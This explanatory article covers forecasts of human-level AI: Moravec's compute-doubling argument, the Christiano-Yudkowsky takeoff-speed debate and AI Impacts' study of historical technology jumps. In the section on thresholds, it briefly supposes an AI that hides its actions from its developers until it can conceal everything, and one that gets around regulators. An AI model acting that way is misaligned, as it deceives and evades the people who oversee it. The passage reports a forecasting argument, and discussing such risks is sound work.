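# Gradual AI progress and the compute-doubling argument for human-level machines

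## What gradual progress means, and where the argument came from

The compute-doubling argument is used to estimate when machines will reach human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as a capable person. In its simplest form, it rests on two claims: AI systems become more capable as their computing power grows, and computing power keeps doubling. If both are true, machines will reach human level after some number of doublings. They can get there gradually, because no single invention has to close the whole gap. The roboticist Hans Moravec has defended versions of this argument since the 1970s. Moravec (1998) made the first claim in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, writing that AI systems tend to improve about as fast as their builders get faster hardware.

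The compute-doubling argument is part of a wider view that AI improves through many ordinary steps. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, holds this view without relying on the argument's arithmetic.

### The units

Compute means computing power, or an amount of calculation. Amounts are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal part, such as 2.5 × 1.3. Rates are measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so in an hour (3,600 seconds) it can do about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

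Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity with a doubling time of one year is 8 times as large after three years and 1,024 times as large after ten. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so a millionfold gap (six orders of magnitude) is about 20 doublings.

If a brain performs B FLOP/s and a machine performs C, machines need log2(B/C) doublings to match the brain, and the wait is that number times the doubling time. Moravec (1998) reported in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an excerpt from his book, that computer power doubled every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. A million-fold gap takes about 40 years to close at the oldest of those rates and about 20 years at the newest.

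AI developers use compute mainly for training, the calculation that creates a model, and inference, the calculation that runs it. If training a model takes 10^25 FLOP and each answer it produces takes 10^15, the training run uses as much compute as ten billion answers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, adds a third use in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*: searching among possible designs before training the final one. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a near-synonym of human-level AI.) The group's working assumption is that searching takes far more compute than training, and training far more than running.

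### What counts as a leap

On the same page, AI Impacts defines a leap, or discontinuity, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level that past progress would lead one to expect. The group measures its size by the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same improvement. In the group's example, the best chess program's score on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list jumped in 2007 by the equivalent of a little over five years of earlier progress.

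AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new device now brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years have passed, the discontinuity is worth 95 years. The group reports a jump as substantial if it is worth at least ten years and as large if it is worth at least a hundred, and the chess jump is too small for either category.

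To apply this definition, someone has to decide what the past trend was (a straight line or an exponential, and starting when). When data are sparse or noisy, that decision can determine whether a discontinuity appears. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only where a researcher judges that a point clearly departs from an established trend.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, also depends on how steep the trend already was. On an exponential trend, a sudden gain by a factor of k equals log2(k) doubling times of progress. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which amounts to six years of progress in a field that doubles every two years, but one year in a field that doubles every four months. So the faster a field normally improves, the larger an advance must be to qualify as a discontinuity.

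### Smooth, fast and near

Gradual progress, also called continuous progress, is progress without large discontinuities. Progress can be gradual whether it is fast or slow, and whether human-level AI is near or far. Its speed depends on the slope of the progress curve, while how soon human-level AI arrives depends on both the slope and the distance remaining.

A smooth curve can be very steep. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years without any discontinuity. Real measurements have climbed at about that pace. The evaluation group METR measures software tasks by the time a skilled person needs, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) reports that this length for the best model rose from roughly 5 minutes in early 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, a 58-fold increase in under two years,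 though the later number has wide error margins. If a system doubles every four months, it goes from a quarter of some human benchmark to matching it in eight months, so smoothness alone does not guarantee much warning.

The distinction also matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Some writers have called a gradual takeoff a "slow takeoff," which is misleading because gradual change can still happen in a short time.

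Moravec's image of gradual progress shows how it can still look abrupt up close. He pictured human skills as a landscape and computer performance as a flood rising over it. The physicist Max Tegmark later drew the picture, and LifeArchitect's *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces his caption, in which height stands for how hard a task is for computers and sea level for what computers can do. The water rises gradually, but a person standing on one hill sees dry ground for decades and then sees it all flood over a short period.

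### McCarthy and Moravec

The argument began as a disagreement at Stanford in the 1970s between Moravec and his adviser, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the university's AI laboratory. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec was trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of images, and he found the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, hopelessly slow at even that small part of seeing. He concluded that computers were much further from doing the work of a whole nervous system.

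Moravec set out the case at length in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976). He compared the PDP-10 with the human nervous system and estimated that the gap was about a million-fold (he later redid the estimate using the retina). He then argued that the gap could close in ten years. A small computer nearly as powerful as the PDP-10 already cost only $1,000, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them, and a million of them would roughly equal a brain. Moravec expected the price of computing to fall 100-fold in the next five years, as cheap processors went into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the five years after that. A million dollars would then buy all million computers.

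About half of the 20 doublings came from wiring together a thousand cheap machines instead of using one large one, and the other half came from falling prices. The forecast also assumed that prices would fall faster than before. They had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate the same purchase would not have been possible until about 1991.

The essay is also an early statement of gradualism. Moravec complained that leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, in which researchers would first find the laws of intelligence and then easily build it. He thought AI's problems were engineering problems that could be solved through "incremental improvements and occasional insights into sub-problems". He compared AI to flight. Aircraft designers refined their theory of lift after they had engines strong enough to get poor aeroplanes off the ground, and Moravec expected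 AI researchers to refine their theories once they had powerful enough computers.

McCarthy replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought existing computers, with good enough programs, could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". He also called it "simply false" that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems.

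McCarthy backed this last point with a calculation. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process one large picture as fully as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine, the KL-10, would do the same work in about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, somebody should have been able to demonstrate a computer that saw as well as a person, only very slowly.

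This objection shows that Moravec had overstated how much researchers already knew, but it weakens his main point less. He wanted the extra computing power largely so that researchers could test rival schemes that were then too slow to try, and use the results to improve them. A researcher who has to wait two days for each picture will not compare many schemes. McCarthy's calculation covers the compute needed to run a finished vision program, but Moravec also wanted enough to develop one.

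McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed. The two were closer on vision than on reasoning. McCarthy had added a "perhaps" for vision. Moravec, in his later essay *Ripples and Puddles* on the website Edge, allowed that the missing-concepts view could seem plausible for reasoning but called it preposterous for sensing, since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

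Neither man changed his mind on the main question. Three decades later, in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". When a machine needed enormous amounts of calculation to match a person, as in chess, he took it as a sign that its designers did not understand how to do the task efficiently. Forecasters can count hardware doublings but have no comparable way to count missing ideas. McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive.

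History gives each of them some support. Moravec's ten-year schedule failed, partly because nobody paid for the machines. He recalls that for decades, until around 1990, the computers available to AI researchers got cheaper but stayed at about one million operations per second. By the middle of the 1990s, expensive workstations were a hundred times faster, and robots began to manage tasks that had been far beyond them, such as driving long distances at speed. The timing fits his view, but this is only one episode, and researchers were also improving their methods in those years, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from hardware.

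More recently, Albanie, who now works on evaluating AI systems, spent months designing specialised systems for computer vision. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more compute beat his approach.

McCarthy's doubts about the ideas of 1976 have also held up, and Moravec has conceded part of the point. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, Moravec thinks AI has broadly followed the course he forecast but admits to one misjudgement. He expected programmers to build advanced AI from modules written for particular functions, and did not foresee how quickly neural networks, which develop their abilities from data, would come to pass as human in conversation. But neural networks also need vastly more compute than any machine of the 1970s could supply. McCarthy's stronger claim, that those machines would have been enough with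 the right program, remains unsupported because nobody has written that program.

### What the argument needs

Turning this history into a forecast takes five premises.

1. Human-level AI requires no leap. If one missing idea separates today's systems from human ability, the date depends on when somebody has the idea, and counting doublings will not reveal it.
2. There is a usable estimate of the brain's computing power. It can be rough, since a tenfold error shifts the count by only 3.3 doublings.
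3. Someone can measure the stock of machines, and has decided which machines to count. The answer differs greatly between one computer that a laboratory can afford and installed compute, the combined capacity of all AI chips in existence. Moravec's colleagues spent years with slow machines while computing in general grew cheaper around them.
4. Growth stays steady for the whole count. An error in the doubling time is more serious than an error in the brain estimate when many doublings remain, because it multiplies the entire wait.
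5. Software keeps pace, so that people find programs and training methods that turn new hardware into new abilities without a long delay. Moravec expected them to do so by experiment, once they had the machines to experiment on.

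## Why no single breakthrough may be needed

Counting doublings gives a date for human-level AI only if researchers can reach it without first making some missing discovery. Paul Christiano defended that premise in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". Its best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section and then debated it with Christiano in a live chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

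### Christiano's argument

Christiano starts from the idea that people can usually build a worse version of a machine before a good one. If a company can build an AI powerful enough to transform the world, somebody could have built a slightly weaker AI a little earlier, with less money and less research.

He then argues that the weaker AI would be nearly as valuable as the full version, since it would bring almost as much military power and economic growth almost as fast. People would therefore build it as soon as they could. By the time anyone finishes the full version, the weaker one has already changed the world, so the final improvement adds only a little. The same reasoning applies to the weaker version's predecessor, and so on back to today's systems.

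Christiano also argues from investors' incentives. Suppose a group can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that would transform the world but not take it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. A sudden leap to the more powerful AI could happen only if every investor had passed up that chance.

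Yudkowsky agrees that weaker versions come first. He disputes that a slightly weaker AI is nearly as useful as the stronger one, and that investors would recognise the right approach early enough for many of them to fund it.

Christiano rejects the idea that advanced AI will emerge suddenly, but he still expects explosive growth afterwards. Garfinkel (2020) treats explosive growth as a separate hypothesis in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*.

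### Measuring takeoff by world output

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world has seen.

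AI Impacts looked for past exceptions to this pattern, when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. This seems to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard. The precedent favours Christiano, although estimates of prehistoric output are rough and there have been only a few such accelerations.

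Smooth AI progress can still fail the test for a slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may start as such a small part of the economy that its growth barely affects total output until AI is about to dominate. Christiano replied with a worked example. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1 unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 unit to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, taking the total from about 1 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output pushes that slightly past a doubling, so this takeoff barely counts as slow.

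Even when AI output follows a smooth exponential, small changes in its growth rate can determine whether the takeoff is fast or slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. Leaving ordinary growth aside, the economy has then grown by only about 50 percent in the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast. If AI output grows 2.5-fold each year, the economy nearly triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow.

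When he wrote the essay, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance. In the same reply he raised this to 40–50 percent, with nearly all of it on outcomes close to the boundary, and put the chance of a truly abrupt jump below 10 percent. He expected progress to be somewhat slower than his simple model predicted, because people and AI produce more together than separately and because new computers take time to build. But companies might devote much of their AI labour to AI research, which would speed up progress.

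Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objects to using economic output as a measure at all. He cares about when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks economic growth is only loosely connected to that. Growth comes after companies have deployed a technology widely, which can take years, and an AI seeking power might not need to wait that long. He compares this with European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but on his reading of the data, growth in world output did not speed up much until around 1850.

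Kokotajlo describes scenarios in which the test would misclassify a gradual takeoff as fast and a sudden one as slow. In the first, AI could improve gradually and in plain view, but if deployment takes several years, growth could jump from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period at about 30 percent. In the second, a government could take over the country's main computing centres and suddenly produce a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. That AI might defeat its opponents and still be too expensive to transform the economy for years. Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by how much warning people get, how well they understand the risk and how many groups have comparable systems.

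This is a good reason not to treat output as a measure of danger. It weakens Christiano's underlying argument less, because AI still improves step by step in the slow-deployment scenario.

As of December 2026, world output has not come close to either kind of doubling. Christiano thought the biggest question was how large AI revenue would become before AI transforms the economy, and that revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely. In his reply he guessed that revenue was in the billions and growing perhaps two- to fourfold a year. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, roughly a thousandth of world output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in a little over four years. Anyone who expects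 superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) much sooner than that should expect a fast takeoff by this test, even if the technology improves smoothly.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The most common argument for a leap in AI progress comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and split from a common ancestor recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans build cities. If a small change in the brain produced such a large change in results, a small change in an AI might too.

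In his account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander notes that the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second brought mathematics and spaceships. The roughly seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are a little over 1 percent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and the same share of the time since AI research began in the 1950s is about one year. Alexander calls this a very forced comparison. But if AI did follow the same schedule, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year, and a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output beforehand.

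Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for ability in science or technology, so it could easily have left simple improvements in those abilities unused. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the company creates one, sales jump overnight, but only because its managers had ignored an obvious way to make money for years.

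AI Impacts makes a similar reply and adds that human success may owe more to groups than to individuals. Language lets people share inventions, so a modest difference between brains could lead to a vast difference between societies. AI Impacts also considers a version of the argument in which larger brains explain human success, so adding hardware to an AI might bring disproportionate gains. It answers that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approached human level.

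Yudkowsky thinks these replies explain why evolution didn't select for general intelligence, but that what evolution produced is still evidence about AI. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains turned out to be able to design nuclear plants. This took relatively few new genes. So there must be some way to gain a great many abilities at once through a small change in design, and AI researchers might come across it too. In his view, Christiano has shown only that AI development could go differently from evolution, not that it will go smoothly.

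A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, argued that such changes almost certainly existed, since humans evolved, so the question is whether AI developers would fail to find similar ones. Christiano can accept that such changes exist as long as developers find them early, while their systems are still weak, because a large improvement to a weak system leaves it fairly weak. Developers search for useful abilities, so they have a better chance than evolution did of finding these changes early, but they could still find an important one late.

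### A simple core of intelligence

Intelligence might also rest on one simple algorithm. If researchers haven't found it yet, finding it could bring most of the remaining progress at once. If deep learning already is that algorithm, researchers may mainly need more hardware, which fits the compute-doubling argument.

AI Impacts is unconvinced by the argument that intelligence may be simple enough for AI progress to jump suddenly. People have invented many simple things, but large jumps in technology have been rare, so simplicity alone does not make a jump likely. The group would change its mind if it had strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

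Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, tries to supply the first of these in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind current chatbots, are the wrong kind of algorithm. He uses "AGI" only for a system that could, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He does not expect LLMs ever to do this, even with better training and tools.

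Byrnes's evidence for an alternative is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it runs more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome. People used that one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, although their ancestors needed none of these on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program with human abilities. So a powerful learning algorithm exists that researchers have failed to work out despite decades of effort.

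Byrnes expects the discovery to change AI very quickly. He guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could train and run a human-level AI, with about a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. He thinks that once the new approach does anything clearly impressive, researchers will need between zero and 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. This would take at most about two years, and it might happen within a single training run.

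Christiano's argument implies that a weaker version of brain-like AI would be useful first. Byrnes doubts this for two reasons. First, LLMs can already do so much that few people will pay attention to a new approach until it does something LLMs can't. Second, brains learn differently from LLMs. LLMs pick up abilities quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this also limits how far they can go beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work out its understanding for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but taking it far past that level took very little more.

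Byrnes also argues that progress can be gradual only if some bottleneck keeps the new AI below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, while still letting it do impressive things. He can't see what that bottleneck would be, because developers could quickly add more artificial neurons, run the system faster or make copies of it. If they got stuck on details, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

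Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. To show that such a valuable idea could still remain undiscovered, he gives Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as examples of inventions that could have come years earlier. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve despite a $1 million prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. The problem had been open for more than 160 years, so it still shows that a valuable idea can take a long time to find. But the proof makes it harder to maintain another of his predictions, that LLMs will remain ordinary research aids comparable to Google or programming tools.

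The weakest part of Byrnes's case is the step from a simple algorithm to fast progress. The basic recipe for an LLM is also simple, yet developers spent years improving it. Evolution works through small changes that generally have to be useful when they appear, so the brain's method may combine several separate improvements. Researchers who found only some of them might build an AI that was mediocre or needed a thousand times more compute than a brain. Companies with large data centres could use that AI while others looked for the missing improvements. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that the long series of improvements to LLMs reflects their heavy dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like AI would not share. His reply depends on the new algorithm working efficiently almost from the start, which nobody can check until someone finds it.

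If Byrnes is right, people already have the necessary hardware in their homes, and researchers still need an idea. His position resembles McCarthy's, except that Byrnes suggests a particular place to look for it. He forecasts "probably 5–25 years", with little confidence.

### Copying a finished system

Some people think AI could cause sudden change because software is easy to copy. Developers may need years to produce the first human-level AI, but they could then start a million copies almost immediately, and the world's supply of intelligence would seem to jump.

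AI Impacts replies that the same is true of nearly all software. When a company releases a better audio player, it can distribute millions of copies at once, but each copy replaces a slightly worse player already on the same computer.

Copying a program cannot create a jump by itself. Suppose a million computers each run a program that does $10 of work per hour, and a new version that does $11 of work per hour replaces it on every machine overnight. The total rises from $10 million an hour to $11 million, or 10 percent, which matches the improvement in a single copy because the number of computers stays the same. If the new version did $100 of work per hour instead, the total would rise tenfold because each copy would be ten times as good. Copying would spread that jump across a million machines in one night, making its effects far larger than if the company had to build each copy by hand.

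Training an AI usually takes far more compute than running it, so a developer that has just trained a human-level system will have enough chips to run a great many copies. But those chips were also available to run the previous system, so the increase in total ability depends on how much better the new system is.

This reply works only if the new program has a slightly worse predecessor. If the previous program could do only $1 of work and the new one could do $100, copying would make the change extremely abrupt. So the ease of copying can't settle whether progress will be gradual, though it makes the answer more important.

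### New technologies and uneven skills

The first version of a new technology may already score high on some measures. The first aeroplane flew neither far nor fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build much narrower ones first. Perhaps the first AGI will also start high, but on a more important measure.

AI Impacts answers that people have usually already been making progress on important measures by other means. If AGI suddenly had a new ability that could revolutionise the economy, it would also cause a jump in older measures, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. For a new technology to start high on a measure that matters, it would have to beat all the existing ways of achieving the same end by a wide margin.

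The argument from uneven skills is harder to dismiss. To replace a person completely, a machine has to be good enough at every part of the job, so its weakest skill determines when it can take over. By then it may be far better than people at everything else. For example, a self-driving car that is safe in all conditions might be much better than any human at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety could improve suddenly once such cars became common.

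People can often avoid this kind of jump by using machines for part of a job. Drivers already use computers for navigation, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement there. But some skills are hard to separate. As AI Impacts acknowledges, a human driver can't use a computer's fast reactions if the computer can't drive safely. Jumps are therefore more likely in jobs that people and machines can't easily share.

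Because AI skills are uneven, an AI that meets the full definition of "human-level" will probably do many tasks much better than a person. If people wait until then to call it human-level, the change will look more sudden than the improvement in its separate skills. *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and argues that no single threshold of ability has special significance, and that AGI will have no immediate effect on the world. On that view, comparing AGI to nuclear weapons leads to bad predictions.

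### Yudkowsky's case for thresholds

Yudkowsky puts more weight on such comparisons. He mainly objects that a system can contain 95 percent of its successor's technology without having even 10 percent of its impact. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but the prototypes didn't fly at 20 percent of its speed. He argues that people can always find something continuous in an invention's history afterwards, but that this doesn't mean they would have seen gradual change in anything they cared about.

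Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, each split atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. If each split causes 0.999 more on average, the reaction dies out after about 1,000 splits in total for each one that started it. If the average is 1.001, the number of splits grows by 0.1 percent with every generation, and after 10,000 generations it is more than 20,000 times as large. A tiny change in the reactor can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. Christiano expects that AI that speeds up research only a little will come first.

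Yudkowsky also sees thresholds in society. He notes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would change little. Weaker AI might have only a small effect on the economy while regulation holds it back, until an AI is powerful enough to get around regulators altogether. An AI that meant to act against its developers' wishes would also face a threshold. If it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, it would do best to wait until it could hide everything, so people would see nothing before then.

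The general reply to arguments from thresholds is that manufacturers will spend more to reach a valuable threshold, so value for money need not jump when they cross it. AI Impacts imagines that guns suddenly become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to about a hundred times more to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since they brought a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar. The reply works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is, because otherwise they won't bid up the cost of a small change that would make a machine vastly more useful.

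Yudkowsky makes much the same point about secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for important facts that people could discover but few know. Yudkowsky says Christiano can be right only if nobody can spend $1 billion on the crucial path to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. In practice, people often develop important technologies in neglected parts of large fields. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, companies were already investing billions in better software. But according to Yudkowsky, no other team of about 15 people with comparable corporate computing power was trying to build anything like it.

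Christiano interprets AlphaGo differently. Individual programmers had written the best earlier Go programs, and then a large laboratory took over. He expects rapid gains when a neglected problem first receives heavy investment, and he thinks they are much harder to repeat in an industry that has already spent trillions. He grants that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

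Yudkowsky's examples show that near-misses can be almost worthless, so Christiano's rule has exceptions, but they don't show how common such exceptions are. Yudkowsky objects that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and demands that his opponents disprove it, and says one could write an equivalent essay with sudden progress as the default. Alexander thinks smooth progress is a reasonable default. AI already helps researchers a little, so Yudkowsky has to assume that further improvements will add almost nothing for a long stretch and then suddenly bring superintelligence. Alexander considers that a more specific prediction that needs its own evidence. AI Impacts stresses that large jumps have been rare in past technology, which also supports treating smooth progress as the default.

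### What each side expects to see first

Christiano expects AI to become steadily more useful in one field after another. Once its output in a field matches that of people, he expects that output to take about a year, rather than weeks, to double in value. In 2021 he used Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, as an example. He expected programming assistants to be bad at first and improve gradually, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and roughly doubling annually. He also expected annual AI revenue and research spending to reach trillions of dollars before AI became powerful enough to end the world, and thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before then.

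Yudkowsky was less willing to say what would happen before the end. He told Christiano that he wouldn't have the right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. He could imagine self-driving cars, much stronger programming assistants and a $100 billion industry in AI companions, but he expected regulation to keep AI from adding much to world output. He thought the system that finally mattered might be an odd prototype that had never earned much money. Christiano objected that someone who makes so few predictions shouldn't claim events have proved him right. Yudkowsky agreed that 10 percent growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

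Byrnes expects a world much like today's, with better and cheaper LLMs that people take for granted. He expects the approach that leads to superintelligence to look unimpressive and get little use until less than two years before superintelligence arrives. His view is easier to test in one respect, because he expects LLMs to stall. If LLMs start running large, open-ended projects without human help, he will have been wrong about them, whether or not a simpler algorithm exists. If they stop improving well short of that, the steady progress Christiano expects will have stopped too, at least for this kind of AI.

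Revenue also helps distinguish these views. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, which fits Christiano's forecast of rapidly growing commercial use, and the growth has been much faster than he expected for Codex. But Yudkowsky had also allowed for an AI industry of about that size, and Byrnes expects LLMs to be widespread. Revenue and research spending in the trillions would be stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since he called that part of Christiano's forecast "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model.

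## How often past technologies advanced in jumps

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to expect smooth progress by default, and the history of technology offers one way to check. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured how often technologies had leapt ahead of their past trends and looked for circumstances that made a leap more likely.

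### How the researchers searched

They began by looking for examples, posting questions on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offering $50 to $500 for strong historical cases. This produced about ninety suggestions, about fifty of which they had not finished investigating by the end of 2019.

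For each case, the researchers needed something to measure. A new cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, what the cotton costs or how many workers get hurt. The researchers preferred measures with clear data and rejected those that nobody would care about. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

AI Impacts treated each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly followed some other curve. One surprising data point did not change the growth rate it expected, but after two in a row it usually treated the faster growth as a new trend. It found no robust jumps (clear breaks with an established trend) in book production, because the figures were noisy and came only every fifty or a hundred years.

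The researchers found 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress, 39 of them worth more than a hundred. Of those 39, only 14 were robust. Ten events caused all 14, since one event can raise several related measures at once.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
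| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
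| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps led to no further progress for a long time. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and shipbuilders took about four decades to build a larger ship.

### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match the blast from one kilogram of it. Chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, doubling about once every 500 years. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500, or 2,250 times as high as the best chemical explosive. That is about 11 doublings, which would have taken some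 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' more exact figures give about 7,000 years, and other reasonable choices of trend still give more than 3,000.

However, there is no sign of a similar jump in explosive energy per dollar. An early bomb with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT cost about $335 million to manufacture, in 2014 dollars, or $16,800 per ton. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bombs, over the nine that the United States had built by 1946 raises the figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

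Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, also considers how much easier nuclear bombs were to deliver. He estimates that they roughly matched firebombing on cost during the war, even including the Manhattan Project, and were about ten times cheaper by 1950. By his estimate, the weapons took about four years to build and another four to become much better than conventional explosives. That was very fast for an economy that took about 20 years to double, but far less abrupt than 7,000 years of progress in one day.

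Penicillin is a famous invention, but progress against syphilis stayed roughly on trend when the drug was introduced, according to AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends*. American factories began to mass-produce penicillin between 1942 and 1944. Reported syphilis cases in the United States fell by about 80 percent over fifteen years, but the largest departure from the trend, in 1944, equaled only four years of progress. Those records begin in 1941, so there is little earlier trend to compare with. Death records go back to 1916, and their largest departure equaled five years of progress. It came around 1940, two years before the country had made enough penicillin to treat even ten patients.

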